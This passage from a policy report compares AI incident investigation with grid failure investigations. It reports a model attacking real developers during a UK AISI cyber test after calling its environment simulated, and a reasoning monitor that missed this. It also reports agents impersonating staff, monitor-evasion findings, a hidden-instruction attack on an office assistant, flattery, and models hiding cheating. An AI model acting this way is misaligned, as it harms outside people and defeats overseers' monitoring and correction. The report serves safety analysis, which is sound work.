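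By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described the results of its commands as fabricated in 89 percent of runs, so AISI left the model out of the main replay. But such reasoning is poor evidence that a setting is fake, since Mythos 5 also described a real person as fake. OpenAI has also found such reasoning in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic from ordinary work. AISI recommends that testers count harmful conduct as a failure even when the model has described the setting as simulated.

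### Which causes are still unsettled?

The investigators agree that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in a way that let it continue its task. They do not know why it developed this tendency. AISI suspects that training favored models that reasoned toward whatever conclusion let them finish, but AISI had no access to the training records.

Anthropic investigated and found no single cause. It found examples of biased reasoning during training, but they did not become more common as training went on, which counts against AISI's explanation. Adding more exercises in good conduct reduced the habit on a separate test. Both organizations could be partly right if ordinary training left an existing habit in place without strengthening it.

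It is also unclear how far a model's written reasoning reveals what drives its behavior. On July 30, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. Measurements of Mythos 5's internal activity gave weak evidence that its statements were more confident than its internal state.

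Anthropic tested a new monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning after the fact. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the agent's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the misconduct reliably.

### What changed afterward

| Area | Change | Connection to the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Test procedure | AISI must now justify internet access for each test, and is adding network controls and live monitoring | Documented response |
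| Test procedure | Anthropic added pre-release tests of the same behavior and set conditions for outside testing partners | Documented response |
| Model training | Anthropic renewed its efforts to remove training tasks that encourage misconduct | Documented response |
| Model training | Newer Claude models attack less often in tests | Followed the incidents; cause disputed |
| Company policy | Anthropic began a regular process for publishing findings about model behavior | Announced with the findings, for a wider purpose |
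| Company policy | Anthropic and OpenAI admitted embedded outside assessors | Followed the incidents |
| Law | The European Commission questioned both companies | Response to their disclosures, according to press reports |
| Law | The sponsor of a US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, called for quicker passage | Cited AISI's findings |

Test procedures changed fastest because the organizations that ran the tests could change them without anyone's approval. Forkast reported that Anthropic paused all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, a week before it disclosed its incidents. AISI's cybersecurity tests no longer allow open internet access as standard, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for misconduct it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers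 in UK cyber test*. AISI (2026) wants test environments to prevent harm even when the model behaves unexpectedly.

None of this binds other testers. In October, agents in an alignment test involving another company, Trajectory Labs, probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff but reached no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

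Changes to training are harder to attribute to incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 31, 2026) discusses both sets of incidents. But biased reasoning had been declining across Anthropic's models for some time, so the incidents cannot explain the whole improvement. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training, and it attributed this change to what it expected from upcoming models.

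#### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff members access much like that of its own employees, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

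OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The details most useful to another developer, such as how an agent got past a monitor, may also be the ones a company most wants to redact. An assessor's access also depends on an agreement with the company, unlike a bank examiner's.

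Two outside researchers, from METR and Redwood, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes several ways an agent could evade that system. When the testing began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI now monitors all such training for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

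#### The European Commission's inquiries

By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters. The Commission's power to fine such companies took effect only after the first incidents.

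Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts these tests outside the Commission's authority, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The answer may depend on whether a test that reaches the live internet by mistake counts as testing in real-world conditions, which the exemption does not cover.

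## Which parts of the grid's method would work for AI?

Most of the method would work for AI, and the early steps would work better than they did for inverters. A developer can keep a full transcript of what a model did, while many solar plants recorded too little to explain a failure. The later steps would work less well because no American law requires anyone to warn other developers about the cause of a failure, and no American agency can turn a finding into a technical requirement for all developers.

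| Step | What happened on the grid | Nearest equivalent for AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Edison's readings showed solar output dropping | Automatic monitors and users' complaints |
| Record | Substation instruments captured the voltage wave | Transcripts and logs, for as long as the developer keeps them |
| Replay | Manufacturers fed the wave into their own inverters | Researchers rerun the model from a saved point |
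| Search for similar cases | Edison and CAISO checked other faults | Each developer searches its own transcripts |
| Repair | One manufacturer added a five-second delay | New instructions, filters, tighter permissions or retraining |
| Warn others | NERC published each cause and sent alerts | Voluntary disclosure |
| Rewrite the requirement | NERC wrote a ride-through standard on FERC's order | Each developer edits its own safety framework |
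| Check that it works | Engineers studied recordings from later faults | Tests before release and monitoring afterward |

### An invented example: the misread invoice

Suppose that 10,000 firms use the same AI model to read invoices and pay them. Each firm runs 1,000 sessions a day, so the model handles 10 million. When a scanner garbles an invoice in one particular way, the model misreads the amount and pays the wrong sum. This happens once in 100,000 sessions. (All these numbers are made up for the example.) Across all the firms, that makes

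10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100 failures a day.

A single firm averages 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.01 failures a day, or one every 100 days. In a 30-day month the model pays 3,000 invoices wrongly, but about 7,400 firms see no failure, 2,200 see one, and 370 see more than one. A firm that finds one wrong payment will probably correct it and blame the scanner. Tests before release would probably miss the problem too, because 10,000 typical sessions have a 90 percent chance of containing no failure.

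Pooled reports would show the pattern quickly. Even if the firms notice and report only one failure in 20, five reports arrive each day, and after a month an engineer has 150 invoices garbled in the same way. Pooling would also show when failures become more common. If a model update triples the failure rate, the daily total of failures rises from about 100 to about 300, while chance alone would move it by only about 10. A single firm would go from one failure every 100 days to one every 33, and might need most of a year to be sure that the rate had changed.

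The solar plants at Blue Cut all stopped at the same moment, so one utility's readings showed the loss. Failures spread across 10,000 firms never appear in one place. The developer comes closest to seeing them all, since its model handles every session, but it sees only the garbled invoice and the amount the model read. Each firm knows that its amount was wrong, usually because a supplier has complained, but knows nothing about the other firms, so somebody has to combine the developer's records with the firms'.

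Reporting laws do not solve this, because no single wrong payment is serious enough to report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved whether one model's failure across many deployments should count as one incident or many.

### Detecting failures and keeping the record

Developers already screen their models' inputs and outputs, run slower checks on the conversations they flag, and periodically review stored logs. These monitors mostly look for harmful or prohibited content, which doesn't include a plausible but wrong amount on an invoice. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

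Agents that act outside the developer's systems are even harder to monitor. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that passes infectious code or instructions to a second agent. The company running the first agent would not see what happened to the second.

People who notice a failure also tend to tell whoever is nearest. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries. They cite a European poll of consumers who had reported a faulty product, in which 81 percent had told the shop or service provider, 26 percent the manufacturer and 10 percent a government agency. In the invoice example, the supplier complains to the firm, the firm may complain to the company that sold it the payment software, and the developer may never hear of it. Wei and Heim suggest separate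 reporting channels for the different groups likely to know about incidents. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for pilots, mechanics, controllers and other aviation workers.

Collecting near misses would add much more data. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim describe, 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public.

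*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what investigators need once they know about a failure. They need a log of all the model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning, and of every action it took through its tools. They also need the exact model version, its settings, a history of changes to the model and the surrounding software, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it.

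Much of this exists when the failure happens but is not kept for long. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing. With a 30-day limit, the developer in the invoice example would delete the record of a firm's first failure before the second one, which comes 100 days later on average.

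Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending that period if an investigation begins, and storing logs longer for agents that handle money or have other risky access. The obstacles are cost, privacy and fear of lawsuits, which Wei and Heim note may lead firms to deliberately keep fewer records. A cheaper compromise would be to keep the full record of any reported session, and only the time, model version and tools used for all others. That would be enough to count sessions and spot a bad update, but it would lose the details of failures that nobody noticed.

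### Replaying a failure and finding others like it

An engineer can investigate the invoice failure by replaying the same garbled invoice to the model 100 times. If the model misreads it every time, the garbling is the cause, and the failure rate is one in 100,000 only because scanners rarely produce that garbling. If the model misreads it once in 100 tries, chance plays a large part, and the firms must have received many more garbled invoices than there were failures. In that case the engineer will need hundreds of runs to tell whether a repair has helped.

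Outside investigators often cannot determine why an AI system failed. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues tried to analyze the case from public information, but they could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's or had recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The two problems would need different fixes. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set up secure access for investigators, on site if necessary.

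Investigators also learn little from replays about why training produced a behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found it had become excessively flattering. OpenAI had all the records, but could only suggest that several changes that each looked beneficial alone had together caused the problem. The engineers who investigated Blue Cut, by contrast, could trace the false frequency trips to one setting. AI investigators will often have to settle for knowing what triggers a failure and what stops it.

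Searching for similar cases works well inside one company, as Anthropic's search of its own transcripts showed, but almost no such searching happens between companies. According to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), the AI Incident Database defines a "variant" as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known incident. That definition covers the 100 misread invoices a day but excludes a rival's model that misreads the same invoices, although the rival would gain most from hearing about the errors.

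A shared format for incident reports would help. CSET's template for mandatory reports covers the type of incident, the harm, the technical details, the people affected and the circumstances. But *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds no agreement on how to analyze incident data or compare it over time.

### Repairing the system and warning others

Someone who finds a failure in an AI system can change its instructions, limit its permissions, add a filter or retrain the model. *AIR* (2026) describes software that does part of this automatically. The software detects an incident, contains the damage, restores a safe state and then writes a rule to stop the same incident from recurring. People checked by hand whether each step had worked, and the software performed robustly with coding agents. In some cases the damage was irreversible, so the software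 could not restore a safe state.

An ordinary program could compare each invoice's total with the sum of its line items and send any mismatch to a person. This check would catch many misreadings by any model, and a firm could install it without waiting for the model's developer, but only if the firm knew that the problem existed.

Aviation has the best-known system for spreading such warnings. Since 1975, pilots and other workers have sent more than two million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The space agency NASA runs it for the FAA, which regulates airlines. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar confidential federal hub for AI, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would probably manage.

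Copying the design does not guarantee that companies will join. The Federal Railroad Administration also asked NASA to run a confidential system, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads took part, and some later left. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would do much better, because they compete fiercely, share little technical information and have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of the FAA's other programs.

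Wei and Heim also find that few reporting systems work well for both industry learning and punishment, because people report less when they fear being fined. NERC is a partial exception, since it both investigates disturbances and enforces the standards. Plant owners still gave it their data, perhaps because few of the problems investigators found were violations. AI developers may be more cautious, because the state laws allow incident reports to be used as evidence in lawsuits. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

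### Who would investigate, and who would write the rule?

One model for American proposals is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and publishes the causes but cannot write rules. Wei and Heim think companies are more willing to take part because the board lacks that power and because they gain access to its findings. A framework proposed in Utah borrows the idea on a small scale. StateScoop reports that companies in the state's AI sandbox, where they can try out products under state supervision, would pledge to publish what their investigations find.

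NERC and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers, are private bodies that write binding rules under a federal agency's supervision. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) names both as models for a "frontier AI regulatory organization". Developers of the most capable AI models would have to join, publish a safety framework and hire independent auditors every year. The audits would at first check whether a company follows its own framework, and later whether it complies with common technical standards, once the organization had adopted some.

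The idea spread quickly in 2026. A contributor to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposed a FINRA-like regulator in April, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for one in July. Days later, the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The administration circulated a draft executive order, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that it stalled. In late October, a task force under Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, was shaping the government's relationship with developers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Separately, Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced a bill that would require companies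 to report high-risk incidents to the federal government, according to PYMNTS.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that companies that might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* supports a body like the grid's but anticipates the same concern. The grid's history partly supports ARI, because industry kept voting down the ride-through standard until FERC's deadline forced a settlement. An AI equivalent of NERC, without a regulator like FERC above it, would probably produce only guidelines. The Cato Institute (2026) makes a related point about FINRA. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and can overrule its most important decisions. Such supervision takes time, and FERC needed almost nine months to approve a standard it had requested.

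An AI regulator would have one advantage over NERC, whose authority covered plant owners but not the manufacturers that understood the inverters. A developer usually both builds the model and runs it, so a rule for developers would apply to the organization that can change the model.

Google's plan has two gaps for learning from incidents. Final audit reports would go only to the new organization, in confidence, whereas NERC published its findings. Google would also leave widely used applications to existing law, so the new organization might not cover the misread invoices, even if a frontier model misread them.

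*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes more direct government involvement. A company would report an incident to an agency, which would then help amend the company's safety and security procedures. This would be quicker than writing a standard, but it would bind only one company, much as the Cruise recall did.

### Checking that the repair works

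Pooled data makes this step faster than it was for the grid, which had to wait for another fault near the same plants. If the invoice failure still happened once in 100,000 sessions, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures in 300,000 sessions, so that result would be fairly good evidence that the rate has fallen. One firm would need 300 days to run that many sessions, but all 10,000 together would need about 43 minutes. If the firms notice only one failure in 20, they would need 20 times as many sessions, which would take about 14 hours.

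The developer should also keep the garbled invoices and test every later version of the model on them. A rule could require this without specifying how the model works, much like the grid's new ride-through standard, which requires owners to show from recordings that their plants stayed on. The tests of Claude showed that a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. This matters less for tests of invoice reading than for tests of misconduct, but evidence from ordinary use is better than test results for both.

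### Can AI behavior have a pass line?

A voltage curve specifies exactly when a plant may trip. Nobody can draw such a curve for a chatbot that flatters its users too much, and people would argue over what a rule against excessive flattery prohibits. Vague rules have failed before. When NHTSA did not make clear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over, some denied that defects existed or sent confusing answers, according to Wei and Heim. One of them later recalled its cars for the same problem.

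Many failures are easier to define, especially when an agent takes an action, such as paying the wrong amount, deleting records it had no permission to touch, or attacking a company outside the test. A regulator could also limit the error rate, for example by setting a maximum number of errors on a fixed set of 10,000 garbled invoices. The grid's own limits came late, and NERC changed its recovery target twice.

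Investigators can start work without a pass/fail threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that reporting can reveal new kinds of harm that regulators did not specify in advance. The lack of a threshold is a good objection to binding rules for tone, advice and persuasion, but a much weaker one to reporting failures in those areas or to rules for the actions AI agents take.

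### Will a repair hold?

Retraining can fail or cause new problems. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which edits to a model made it noticeably worse on several standard tests. In others, models punished for writing about how to cheat learned to hide the cheating. Wei and Heim observe that developers can patch a security flaw, but safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix inside the model. AISI's explicit prohibition did not always stop Mythos 5 either.

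Inverter repairs had side effects too, and engineers found them because they kept studying new disturbances. AI developers can likewise keep studying new incidents. Unlike plant owners, they can also test a repaired model on thousands of old cases in a day.

The objection holds when retraining is the only repair. Where possible, the protection should sit outside the model, like the program that adds up the lines of an invoice, because that program stays the same when the model changes. But this works only if someone can write the check, and no simple program can decide whether medical advice was reckless.

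### Do the lessons last?

*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) gives the best reason to doubt that AI can copy other industries. Aviation regulators require each critical system to average more than a billion flight-hours between failures. Demonstrating that by testing one system would take over 114,000 years, so regulators rely on calculations instead, and nobody can fully check the assumptions behind them. Airliners are nevertheless about as reliable as the calculations predict.

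Downer explains this by how slowly airliners change. Regulators mostly judge a new airliner by the record of its predecessors, which it closely resembles. Manufacturers adopted composite materials and electronic flight controls only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Lessons from crash investigations add up because each new aircraft is nearly the same as the last. For example, after two Comet jets broke up in the 1950s, engineers found that the corners of their windows concentrated stress.

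Concorde broke with that tradition. The 14 that entered service made about 50,000 flights, compared with about 232 million for the Boeing 737 over the same period. One crashed in 2000, and Downer calculates that this made Concorde at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners.

AI models have the 737's volume of use but change more like Concorde. In the invoice example, the model handles 50,000 sessions in about seven minutes, so its users learn about common failures almost at once, but what they learn may not apply to the next model. When AISI published its study of Mythos 5 in October 2026, three months after the incident, Anthropic had released several newer models. A rule that took ten years, as the grid's did, would arrive many model generations too late.

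How long a lesson stays useful depends on what it is about. Ezell and colleagues separate causes in the model and its software from causes in its surroundings, such as the tools it can use and the information it receives. Findings about why Mythos 5 mistook real people for fictional ones may not apply to later models. The finding that a test environment should not have an open internet connection applies to any capable agent. Inverters also changed quickly, so the new grid standard sets the result a plant must achieve and leaves the design to the owner.

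Because AI models can be replaced quickly, a rule for them would need fewer exemptions for old equipment than a grid rule. A developer can withdraw an old model from all its customers on the same day, whereas solar plants with old inverters may keep dropping out for years. This does not apply to models that anyone can download, because their developers cannot recall the copies.

Downer's argument implies that AI cannot reach an airliner's reliability by collecting incidents while its designs keep changing this fast. Investigations could still serve the more modest aim of stopping the same failure from happening again.

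### Would publishing causes help attackers?

Publishing the details of an AI incident can sometimes help people cause the same failure on purpose. Even in the invoice example, a dishonest supplier who knew which garbling raised the amount paid could produce it deliberately. Wei and Heim distinguish between information about security weaknesses, which is risky to share, and information about safety hazards, which an industry needs in order to learn, but they admit that one incident can involve both.

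Careful timing removes much of the risk that publishing a weakness will help attackers. An investigator can warn other developers privately, give them a deadline to repair their systems, and publish afterward. The public account can describe the cause and the safeguard that works without including the exact input that triggers the failure. This is harder when no developer has a reliable repair, as with some tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The details should then stay private for longer, but other developers still need them. The risk of helping attackers justifies controlling who receives the information and when, but not withholding it from everyone, especially since an attacker may already have found the weakness.

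### What if the first incident is a catastrophe?

Learning from incidents can prevent a disaster only if smaller incidents of the same kind happen first. The solar loss at Blue Cut was one of these smaller incidents. German engineers could identify the risk without such an incident by adding up the solar systems that shared one setting.

Developers could make a similar calculation for AI by counting how many copies of a model can move money, change industrial controls or publish software, and asking what would happen if they all made the same mistake. Suppose firms use a model to pay 10 million invoices a day. On January 1, a tax office introduces a new format, which 1 percent of the invoices use, and the model misreads every one of them. The firms would make 100,000 wrong payments that day instead of the usual 100. Anyone who had the new format in December could have found the problem by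 testing the model on it.

Some AI dangers may not cause minor incidents before a catastrophic one. A model could give someone the missing step for a biological weapon, or behave well only while it expects people to catch it misbehaving. A year without incidents would be little evidence against either danger. By Downer's argument, tests before release also cannot prove that a catastrophic failure is extremely unlikely. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes requiring developers to make a "national security case" before deploying a frontier model and to report incidents afterward. Because that case would rest partly on imperfect tests, developers would also need to limit what the model can access, so that a failure the tests missed does less damage.
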